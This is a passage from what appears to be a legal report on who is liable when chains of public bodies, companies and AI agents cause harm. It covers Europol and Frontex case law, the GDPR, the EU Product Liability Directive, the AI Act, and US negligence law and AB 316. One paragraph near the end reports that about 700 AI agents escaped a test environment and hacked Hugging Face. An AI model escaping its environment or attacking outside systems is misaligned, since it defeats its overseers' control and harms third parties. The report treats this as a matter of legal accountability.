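But Brito Bastos argues that it would not be enough. Once the Portuguese court had confirmed the breach, the General Court would need the power to annul an EU decision because of that breach. That would require an exception to the autonomy of EU law, and probably a Treaty change that every member state would have to approve.

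*Composite Procedures, the Violation of Fundamental Rights* goes further and favours letting one court review the whole chain of decisions, most simply the court that already reviews the final act. This would be easiest for the people affected, who would no longer have to work out which authority was dominant. But it would face the same objections as Gaja's proposal, because that court would have to judge acts under another legal system's rules.

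EU lawmakers could avoid a Treaty change by regulating the national stages in more detail. If the regulation on fish farms required ministries to hear affected municipalities, failing to do so would breach EU law, and the EU courts could review that breach. But EU rules would gradually replace national administrative law. Member states might resist this, and Brito Bastos doubts that the EU has the legal power to harmonise their procedures so broadly.

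He also suggests joint review boards as a remedy outside the courts, with officials from the national and EU authorities involved. Lawmakers could allow these boards to apply national law, as they have already done for the ECB. A board might tell the ministry to hear the municipality and send the Commission a new draft. But a court would have to review the board's own decisions, and it is not clear which one.

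## Compensation when the victim cannot tell who caused the harm

Annulling an unlawful decision doesn't compensate for the damage it caused. If a court annulled the suspension in the benefits case, the city would owe the family the missed payments. But the landlord would still have evicted them, and they would still be out €12,000. They would need a claim for damages to recover that money.

Sometimes there is no decision for a court to annul, as when border guards force asylum seekers back out to sea without issuing one. In *Hamoudi v Frontex*, the CJEU (2025) accepted that a damages claim may then be the only effective remedy the EU courts can offer.

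To win damages from an EU body, a person normally has to prove three things:

1. The body committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives people rights.
2. The person suffered damage.
3. The breach directly caused the damage.

The victim also has to prove that this particular body committed the breach. De Coninck (2023), in *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime*, separates attribution, which links conduct to an actor, from causation, which links the conduct to the damage. Suppose two offices hold a confidential file and one leaks it. The victim knows the leak caused the harm, but not which office leaked the file. If the victim sues each office separately, each can blame the other, and the victim may lose both cases even though one office is at fault.

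### Kočner v Europol

Something close to this happened to Marian Kočner. In February 2018 the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová, were murdered. During the investigation, the Slovak authorities gave two mobile phones and a USB drive thought to be Kočner's to Europol, the EU's police cooperation agency. Europol extracted the data and sent it back on an encrypted hard disk. In May 2019 the Slovak press published material from the phones, including Kočner's intimate conversations with his girlfriend.

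Kočner sued Europol for €100,000, partly over the leak and partly over a Europol report that linked his name to "so-called mafia lists". The General Court dismissed the whole claim in 2021. According to Riehle (2024), in *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability*, the General Court found no evidence that Europol was behind the leak or had drawn up the lists.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the ruling on the leak. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Data processing* (2024), Kočner had to show only that unlawful data processing occurred during the cooperation between Europol and Slovakia and that it harmed him. He did not have to show which of them was responsible. Europol and Slovakia were jointly and severally liable, so he could claim full compensation from either.

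The Court awarded him €2,000, or 2% of what he had asked for, and nothing for the mafia lists. Joint and several liability made it easier to find someone to pay, but it didn't increase the compensation for the leak.

### The Europol Regulation

The ruling depends on Europol's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016), which is not very clear about joint and several liability. The term appears only in recital 57, a non-binding introductory paragraph that explains the law. The recital recognises that a victim may not know whether Europol or a member state caused the damage.

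Article 50, which is binding, lets the victim claim compensation from Europol under EU rules or from the member state under national law. This could mean the victim has to sue whichever one was at fault. Advocate General Rantos advised the Court to read the article in the light of the recital. According to De Coninck, one of Rantos's reasons was that the Commission's first proposal already included joint and several liability, partly to spare victims the difficulty of working out who caused the harm.

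As the Court interpreted the Regulation, compensation has two stages:

1. The victim sues Europol in the EU courts or the member state in a national court, and the losing defendant pays the full compensation.
2. If Europol and the member state disagree about who should ultimately bear the cost, Europol's Management Board decides by a two-thirds majority. Its decision is itself open to a court challenge.

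The victim can ignore the second stage. Europol and the national authorities are better placed to work out what happened, because they have the access logs and know who handled the hard disk.

### Article 82 of the GDPR

The GDPR has a similar rule for most other uses of personal data. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If more than one controller or processor is involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, Article 82(4) makes each liable for all of it. Article 82(5) lets the one that paid in full recover the others' shares.

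The victim still has to show that someone broke the GDPR and that this caused the damage. A controller or processor can then escape liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. This helps a victim who has no access to the defendant's records. Under *Kočner*, the victim can even be paid before anyone works out which authority was at fault.

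In the benefits case, the city is probably the controller, and the vendor may be a processor if it scores families on the city's behalf. Merging two people's files could breach the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate. A processor is liable only if it breaks a duty the GDPR places specifically on processors or goes against the controller's lawful instructions. A vendor that did exactly what the city asked might therefore owe nothing, so the family would do best to sue the city.

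Article 82 does not cover harm unrelated to personal data, such as the loss when an agent orders the wrong machine parts.

### WS and Others v Frontex

Frontex, the EU's border agency, runs joint operations with national border guards. De Coninck writes that its representatives routinely answer questions about human rights by saying that Frontex only coordinates what member states do. The Court of Justice examined this defence in two judgments on 18 December 2025.

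The first concerned a Syrian family of six who arrived in Greece in October 2016 and said they wanted to apply for asylum. Eleven days after their arrival, a joint operation by Greece and Frontex took them to Türkiye. They later fled to Iraq because they feared Türkiye would send them back to Syria. They claimed about €136,000 from Frontex.

The General Court dismissed the claim in 2023. It reasoned that only Greece could decide on asylum and returns, so Frontex could not have caused the family's losses.

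In *WS and Others v Frontex*, the CJEU (2025) disagreed. Joint return operations may include only people who have received a written, enforceable return decision. Frontex must check that these decisions exist, although it can't review whether they are right. Frontex argued that it was entitled to trust the documents from national authorities. But Greece had sent it only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show whether anyone had ordered their return.

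The General Court had also treated Greece as solely responsible for what happened on the flight. The Court of Justice held that Frontex could be liable as well (CJEU press release, *Joint return operations*, 2025).

The Court did not decide whether Frontex and member states are jointly and severally liable, because the family had not raised the point in the General Court. EU Law Analysis (2025) had described the case as the first in which the Court would examine their joint liability. The Court remarked that such liability "derogates from the general principles" of EU liability, which suggests that victims need a special law like Europol's. Frontex had argued that joint and several liability would require the General Court to decide whether Greece was liable under Greek law, which it has no power to do. The Portuguese municipality in the fish-farm example faces the same obstacle.

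The family still has to prove that Frontex's failure directly caused their losses. The failure must be the "determining cause", not just something without which the losses would not have happened. In *From Directness to Foreseeability* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Spyridoula Katsoni criticises this test as poorly suited to harm with several causes. She would first ask whether each authority's failure was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. A court would then decide whether to hold the authority liable, based on what the authority could have foreseen.

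Her criticism seems right about the wording. If Greece failed to issue return decisions and Frontex failed to check for them, each can call the other's failure the determining one. But the Court said that judges should not interpret directness narrowly, and it expressly allowed for both authorities to be liable, so the General Court has some room to find in the family's favour.

The General Court had blamed the family's later costs on their own choice to leave for Iraq. The Court of Justice also helped victims by holding that such a choice need not break the causal link if it was a reasonable response to the danger they were in.

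Greece had already agreed to pay the family €75,000 in a settlement at the European Court of Human Rights. If that money covers the same losses, at most about €61,000 of their claim remains.

### Hamoudi v Frontex

Alaa Hamoudi, also from Syria, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with a group of 22 people in April 2020. He says police took their phones and forced them back out to sea, where the Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. He also says a Frontex surveillance plane flew over them twice. He sought €500,000 in compensation from Frontex.

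The General Court dismissed the claim because Hamoudi had not proved conclusively that he was present at the incident. He had asked the court to order Frontex to produce its records of the incident, but the court did not.

The Court of Justice held that this standard of proof was too high. People in Hamoudi's position can hardly collect evidence, especially after the police have taken their phones, while Frontex is likely to have relevant information. Demanding conclusive proof could give the agency "de facto immunity", according to the CJEU's press release *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025).

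Victims therefore need only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that is convincing enough unless someone rebuts it. Hamoudi's detailed statement and a matching article by the investigative outlet Bellingcat were sufficient, even though he couldn't remember the exact date of his journey or name the others in the group. The General Court must now obtain Frontex's records. If nothing rebuts his evidence, the court must treat his account of the pushback as proved.

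### Whether victims still need a special law

*Hamoudi* shows that courts can ease the burden of proof without a special law. The Court relied on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and said more generally that judges must adapt rules of proof that are excessively difficult to meet.

But the lower standard applies only to whether the pushback happened and whether Hamoudi was there. Applicants still have to satisfy all three conditions for liability (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Hamoudi could prove that Greek police forced him out to sea and still lose because he can't show that a failure by Frontex caused it. A future applicant could argue that the same reasoning should lower the standard of proof for causation too, but the Court has not said so.

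| | Europol Regulation | Article 82 GDPR | General rules, as applied to Frontex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the victim have to show who was at fault? | No, if the unlawful processing was part of the cooperation | Partly, but a defendant involved in unlawful processing must prove that it was not responsible | Yes |
| Can the victim claim the whole loss from one party? | Yes | Yes, from any party that is liable | Not decided, but the Court calls this an exception to the general rules |
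| Who settles the final shares? | Europol's Management Board, then the courts | The parties or a court | No general procedure |

The Court sent both Frontex cases back to the General Court, so neither judgment awarded any compensation.

### Dividing the €12,000

Suppose that a court finds the city, the integrator and the vendor jointly and severally liable for the family's loss. (Whether they would be liable under product liability or other current law is a separate question.) The court puts their shares of responsibility at 50%, 30% and 20%. The money then moves as follows:

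1. The family claims €12,000 from the city, which pays all of it.
2. The city claims €3,600 from the integrator and €2,400 from the vendor. These payments are called contributions.
3. The city is left with its own share of €6,000.

If the family sued the integrator instead, the integrator would pay €12,000 and claim back €8,400. Each party would end up paying the same amount as before.

The choice of defendant can matter if the vendor is insolvent and can't pay its €2,400. One possible rule leaves the shortfall with whoever paid the family. Another, which Germany's civil code uses, spreads it among the remaining parties. If the law instead made each party liable only for its own share, the family would bear the shortfall.

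| | Everyone can pay | Vendor insolvent, city bears the shortfall | Vendor insolvent, others share the shortfall | Vendor insolvent, each party owes only its own share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City pays | €6,000 | €8,400 | €7,500 | €6,000 |
| Integrator pays | €3,600 | €3,600 | €4,500 | €3,600 |
| Vendor pays | €2,400 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Family loses | €0 | €0 | €0 | €2,400 |

In the third column, the city and the integrator split the €2,400 in proportion to their shares, 5 to 3, so the city pays another €1,500 and the integrator another €900.

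The city also needs evidence to recover anything from the vendor. If the vendor kept no records of how it produced the score, the city may be unable to prove the vendor's share and have to pay it itself. The city's contract may also cap what the vendor owes. The family avoids these problems, and the city can prepare for them by requiring better logs and insurance when it hires the vendor, which the family had no chance to do.

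### The fairness objection

Joint and several liability can be harsh on someone who did little wrong. Suppose the register's operator is also liable, for supplying the outdated address. Its share under the Shapley values calculated earlier would be 1/12, or €1,000. If every other party were insolvent, it would have to pay the full €12,000. Victims also have a reason to sue whoever has the most money, so a public body or a large company may regularly end up paying for harm caused by small, badly run firms. Some careful suppliers might respond by charging more or refusing to take part in a chain.

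The usual reply is that someone has to bear the loss when a party can't pay, and the family did nothing wrong. The register's operator breached a duty, and its breach contributed to a loss that nobody can neatly divide. Companies in a chain can also choose their partners, check those partners' finances and insure themselves.

I find this reply stronger for the city than for the register.

The city chose the vendor and could have asked about its finances, but the register's operator may be legally required to answer every query and have no control over who uses the data.

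As a compromise, some laws protect minor contributors from having to pay the whole loss. In Texas, a defendant generally has to do so only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, no defendant would pass that threshold, so the family would lose €2,400 if the vendor were insolvent.

The objection is harder to answer in *Kočner*, because the authority that pays may have done nothing wrong. Europol had to compensate Kočner even though he had not shown that it leaked anything. It can ask its Management Board to make Slovakia bear the cost, but the board may not be able to find out who leaked the data either. De Coninck sees a benefit in this, since agencies that might have to pay for each other's mistakes have a reason to agree in advance on who is responsible for what.

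## Who is liable today for harm from a chain of AI agents

Splitting the €12,000 between the city, the integrator and the vendor only makes sense once a court has found each of them liable. For that, the family needs a legal ground for its claim against each defendant, not just proof that the defendant contributed to the loss. Neither the EU nor the United States has a liability law written for chains of agents, so the family would have to rely on rules about defective products, carelessness and data protection, each of which covers only part of the chain.

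### The Product Liability Directive

The newest of these rules is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It covers products that a company first supplies or puts into use in the EU after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 brought this forward by a day). A 1985 directive still governs older products, so it would apply to a chain the city bought in 2025. But if a software update or the system's own learning substantially changes the product, the date of the change counts as the date of supply under the new rules.

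Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. The recitals expressly include AI systems but exclude information, so the family would struggle to argue that an outdated address was a defective product. However, a continuous data service can count as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, and the register tool may be similar enough to qualify.

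### Who can be sued

The family could sue these companies under the directive:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, which here is the integrator
- the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the vendor or possibly the model provider
- the importer or authorised representative of a manufacturer based outside the EU
- anyone who substantially modifies the product without the manufacturer's consent and then supplies it or puts it into service

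A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify one of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

The directive does not list deployers among the liable parties, but the city might still count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured" or develops one for their own use. The city would argue that the directive applies only to commercial activity and that a benefits office is not a business. But the recitals cover products made for publicly funded services, so it isn't clear who would win.

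The integrator is also liable for defective components that it supplied or agreed to include. Under the recitals, it does not agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. This makes the integrator's liability less clear when agents choose their tools while running. An integrator that built the vendor's score into the chain agreed to include it. But if the orchestrating agent found a scoring service by itself, the integrator could argue that it had only made the connection possible. The victim could then sue the company behind the scoring service, but would have to find out which service the agent had used.

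The integrator could also be liable if the orchestrating agent is itself defective. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. An agent that picks its own tools will foreseeably pick a bad one at some point, so a court could find the orchestrating agent defective if it had no safeguard against that.

### Defences that still work

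A component manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. The model provider might argue that its model dropped the warning because the integrator had told it to keep summaries under 100 words. Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

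According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For defective products, this closes much of the gap that Matthias described. The maker of his adaptive lift could not avoid paying an injured passenger just by saying that the lift had learned the behaviour on its own. The executive who missed a meeting would still have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover that kind of loss.

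The integrator also cannot reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to the caseworker's approval, because a third party's mistake does not lower a manufacturer's liability. A disclaimer in a licence does not lower it either. Where several companies are liable under the directive, their liability is joint and several.

### Proving the defect

Suppose a home assistant agent asks another company's agent to free up space on a laptop, and the second agent deletes family photos that had no backup. The laptop's owner normally has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires.

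A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

The owner of the photos could probably rely on the third. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

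In complex cases, if the owner would still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link after seeing the defendant's evidence, the owner only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumptions make it easier to prove that a particular product was at fault, but the owner still has to choose which product to blame. That is manageable with two agents, especially if the assistant's manufacturer agreed to include the other agent and is therefore liable for both. It is much harder if the assistant chose among dozens of services and kept no record of its choice.

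### Getting the evidence

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present technical material in an understandable form. Trade secrecy does not automatically block disclosure, since the court can limit who sees the material. These rules would help with the third-party secrecy that Nissenbaum and her co-authors complained about, but only after someone sues.

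The right covers evidence the defendant holds. National law determines what other companies must hand over, so a family that sues only the integrator may not get the vendor's logs.

A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so a court can presume that it was defective. But the AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a victim would need to rely on a logging duty in another law.

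The victim has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The last condition helps victims of a chain of agents, since it may take months to find out who supplied an agent. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product was first supplied, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

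### Why the family would lose under the directive

The directive covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. A victim can also recover financial losses that result from one of these, such as wages lost after an injury. The recitals exclude "pure economic loss", which is financial loss that doesn't result from any such damage.

| Harm to the family | Does the directive cover it? |
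| --- | --- |
| The €12,000 loss after the eviction | No, it is purely financial. |
| The wrongly merged files | No, because the city uses the data for professional purposes. |
| The invasion of privacy | No, though the GDPR may cover it. |
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses after the eviction | Possibly, if the family can show that a defect caused it. |
| Furniture broken during the eviction | Possibly, but the defendants would argue that the movers caused the damage. |

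The family could therefore prove that the integrator's summary was defective and still recover none of the €12,000. This exclusion affects many jobs companies give to agents, since a wrong payment or a rejected application usually costs people money without injuring them or breaking anything.

### Putting the directive into national law

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on their progress in late summer:

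| Progress | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the count has probably risen since. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

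The national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland is continuing to exclude the scientific-knowledge defence, while Germany is keeping it for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows the softer wording.

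### Supply-chain duties in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies and public bodies but doesn't entitle victims to compensation. A breach can lead to a fine, and it may help a victim prove a defect or carelessness under another law.

According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company or public body becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the city had bought a general office agent to sort its post and then used it to decide which benefits to suspend, the city would have become the provider of a high-risk system, with many more duties than a deployer.

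The original provider must then help the new one by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and, where relevant, giving access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company selling a general-purpose agent can therefore avoid the duty with a well-drafted restriction.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools or other components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models. In the benefits case, the integrator would need agreements with the vendor and the model provider, and could use them to require logs of what passed at each handoff.

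This works only if the integrator knows its suppliers in advance. When an agent finds a tool while running, there may be no agreement covering that tool. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) similarly observes that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Besides assigning competent people to oversee the system, the city would have to follow the provider's instructions for use, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* explains. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace, and public authorities must register their use, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A victim has three years to bring a product liability claim, so a city that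 kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence before the family found a lawyer.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It also introduced fines for breaching the duties to help new providers and to sign supplier agreements.

| Rule | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| Article 73, on incident reporting | 2 August 2026 |
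| Articles 25 and 26, for listed uses such as benefits decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

If the city's chain was in use before December 2027 and its design didn't change significantly, the city and the integrator could have until August 2030 to comply.

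### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. To count as a serious incident, the family's eviction would most likely have to fit the last category.

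The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that a link to its system is at least reasonably likely. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the deadline at no more than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, ten days for a death, and two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause.

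The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the reporting duty in Article 73, so it is hard to say which systems that duty covers before December 2027. The Commission also missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft for consultation that September.

A more basic criticism is that Article 73 is written for harm caused by a single system. It defines an incident as one "of an AI system" and requires that system's provider to investigate the cause. In the benefits case, the vendor could check its scoring system, find that it had calculated the score correctly and decide it had nothing to report. The integrator could find that its agent had shortened the summary as instructed. Neither would see how the two systems had combined to harm the family.

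The wording leaves some room for chains, because an incident includes harm that a system "indirectly" led to. On a broad reading, the vendor and the integrator would both have to report. But Article 73 does not require them to investigate together, so the authority could receive two reports that each describe half of the problem. Providers would also learn of the eviction only if someone told them, and the family may not know the providers exist.

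### National fault law

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims whose claims depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

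National law therefore governs most purely financial losses. The Product Liability Directive leaves these national rules intact, but its presumptions don't apply under them. The family would have to prove that the city or one of the companies was careless and that this carelessness caused the loss, using whatever disclosure rules their country has.

The result could depend on where the family lives. French law allows claims for any type of loss that someone's fault causes. Germany's general rule on negligence protects interests such as health and property but mostly excludes purely financial loss. Under a separate German rule, the state usually pays when officials breach their duties. In Germany, the family might therefore succeed against the city but not against the vendor.

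In either country, the family's best claim may be against the city under Article 82 of the GDPR, which also covers purely financial losses.

### American negligence and agency law

In the United States, liability for agents depends mostly on state law. Suppose a private insurer in California used the same chain to stop a customer's disability payments. (A private company is a simpler example because American cities have special immunities.) The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) sets out the state's general negligence rule, which holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The customer could argue that the insurer was careless to expect 90 approvals an hour, or that the integrator was careless to let summaries omit warnings.

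American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract or other special relationship. The customer would therefore have a better chance suing the insurer for breach of contract than suing the vendor for negligence.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrongdoing. An employer is usually liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the insurer would be liable for the caseworker's. The insurer usually wouldn't be liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, which the integrator probably is.

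The law of agency covers people and companies that act on someone else's behalf, so an AI agent is not legally an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This can help victims, because a company can't easily claim that its software exceeded its authority, as it might with an employee. But it also means that a company can't be vicariously liable for the software's wrongdoing, because the law doesn't treat software as capable of wrongdoing. The victim has to find a person or company that was at fault, or rely on a rule that doesn't require fault.

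### Recent court cases

Although software can't be a legal agent, the company that supplies it can. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that employers made the hiring decisions. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

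In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her teenage son, who had used Character Technologies' chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her argue that the chatbot app was a product and that Google was liable as a component manufacturer because of its alleged role in the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

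These rulings make it harder for suppliers to get a case dismissed just because another company dealt with the victim. But in both cases the plaintiff could name the companies involved, and neither case was about agents from different companies passing tasks to one another.

### California's AB 316

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as one who had tried. The airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages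 and fees.

Industry groups worried that the law would also stop defendants from presenting evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to address this. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), defendants can still present evidence on:

- **Causation:** the vendor could argue that its score didn't cause the loss because a warning in the file should have stopped the suspension.
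- **Foreseeability:** the model provider could argue that it had no reason to expect this kind of harm from a general-purpose model.
- **Comparative fault:** the integrator could argue that the insurer deserves most of the blame for rushing its caseworkers.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami applied comparative fault to a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, who had looked away to pick up a phone, and 33% to Tesla. AB 316 would not prevent this kind of division, because the driver is a person and not an AI system.

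The victim still has to prove every part of the claim, so AB 316 doesn't help someone who can't show which company was careless. In a chain of agents, its main effect is to make defendants blame one another instead of the software. The vendor can argue that the integrator built a bad agent, but not that the agent alone was to blame.

### Whether missing records defeat claims

In June 2026, Srinivasan argued on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that this is not enough when agents from several companies work together. Suppose company X's agent passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and the harm comes from how the three interact. Three legal approaches then run into trouble:

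1. **Component liability** assumes that someone chose the components, but here an agent assembled the product while it was running.
2. **Vicarious liability** requires someone who authorised the action, and no person authorised this combination of agents.
3. **Joint liability for negligence** requires evidence of what each company contributed, which is nearly impossible to provide without a record of what passed at each handoff.

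Srinivasan considers the missing records the main problem and wants lawmakers to require logs at every handoff, with a verifiable identity for each agent. Lawmakers would also decide how to divide liability among the companies, perhaps by presuming that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible.

The opposing view is that courts can handle these cases under existing law by holding the deployer liable. A victim usually knows which company or public body stopped their payments or sent them a bill. They can sue it, and it can then recover money from its suppliers. The Air Canada passenger didn't need to know who had built the chatbot. AB 316 supports this approach because it covers anyone who used the AI system, not just its developers.

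American courts also have ways of helping victims who can't tell which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened. A court could treat companies in a chain similarly, though it would have to extend both rulings. Both hunters had been careless, and the medical staff had all been responsible for the same unconscious patient, whereas a tool supplier may have done nothing wrong and never have heard of the victim.

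The opposing view is persuasive when the deployer already has a legal obligation to the victim, as an insurer does under a policy or a city does under benefits law. The victim can then win without knowing which agent failed, and missing records mainly hurt the deployer.

A victim's claim is weaker when the victim had no prior dealings with the deployer. Suppose a small shop's purchasing agent hires other agents, and one of them floods an unrelated company's website with orders until it crashes. The shop may have chosen a reputable product and set sensible limits, so the company might be unable to prove that the shop was negligent. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help either, because it compensates only natural persons. Without handoff records, the company might never learn whose agent placed the orders and therefore whom to sue.

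## Naming an answerable party before the chain runs

Victims would not have to search for someone to sue if a person or company had accepted responsibility for the chain in advance. Britain has done something similar for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of the car is not criminally liable for harm it causes while driving itself, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface. A 2018 law requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or the software failed in order to be paid.

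There are four main ways to do this for a chain of agents:

| Proposal | Who accepts the duty | What triggers it | What it covers | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named owner | One person or organisation | Starting the chain | Everything the chain does | The owner can't change the chain or can't pay. |
| Supplier contracts | Each supplier, towards its direct customer | A breach of the contract | The customer's loss, often up to a cap | The supplier goes bankrupt, or the loss exceeds the cap. |
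| Liability firebreak | The company behind an agent, or the person who renews its authority | Reaching a set point in the task | All the work that other agents do for it | The company always chooses to ask a person. |
| Insurance | An insurer, in return for a premium | A valid claim against the insured | What the insured legally owes, up to a limit | The policy excludes the loss, or nobody is legally liable. |

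### One owner for the whole chain

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation cited in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). OpenAI ran them all, so we can tell that it is the company that should answer without working out each agent's share. Slabe proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm caused by a company's AI agents.

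Victims also need a way to find the owner. *The Agents are Escaping* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and went to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward only after ten days. A lesser-known operator might never come forward. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Hadfield and Anderljung (2025) point out that training an agent to behave well doesn't assure anyone that a human will be held accountable if a user orders the agent to do something illegal. They propose shared technical systems outside the agents, which could link an agent to the person or company behind it.

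In the benefits case, the city is the obvious owner because it chose to use the chain and the family already deals with it. It could also name an official to explain the chain's decisions and fix its faults. That official would need the power to stop the chain and change the target of 90 approvals an hour. Otherwise they would be as powerless as an approver who sees only a summary. The city should still pay, since few officials could afford to compensate every family.

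A named owner helps less when agents from different owners deal with one another. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes that cross platforms. Each agent might then have an owner, but nobody would have agreed to answer for what the agents did together.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government published its framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA updated the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

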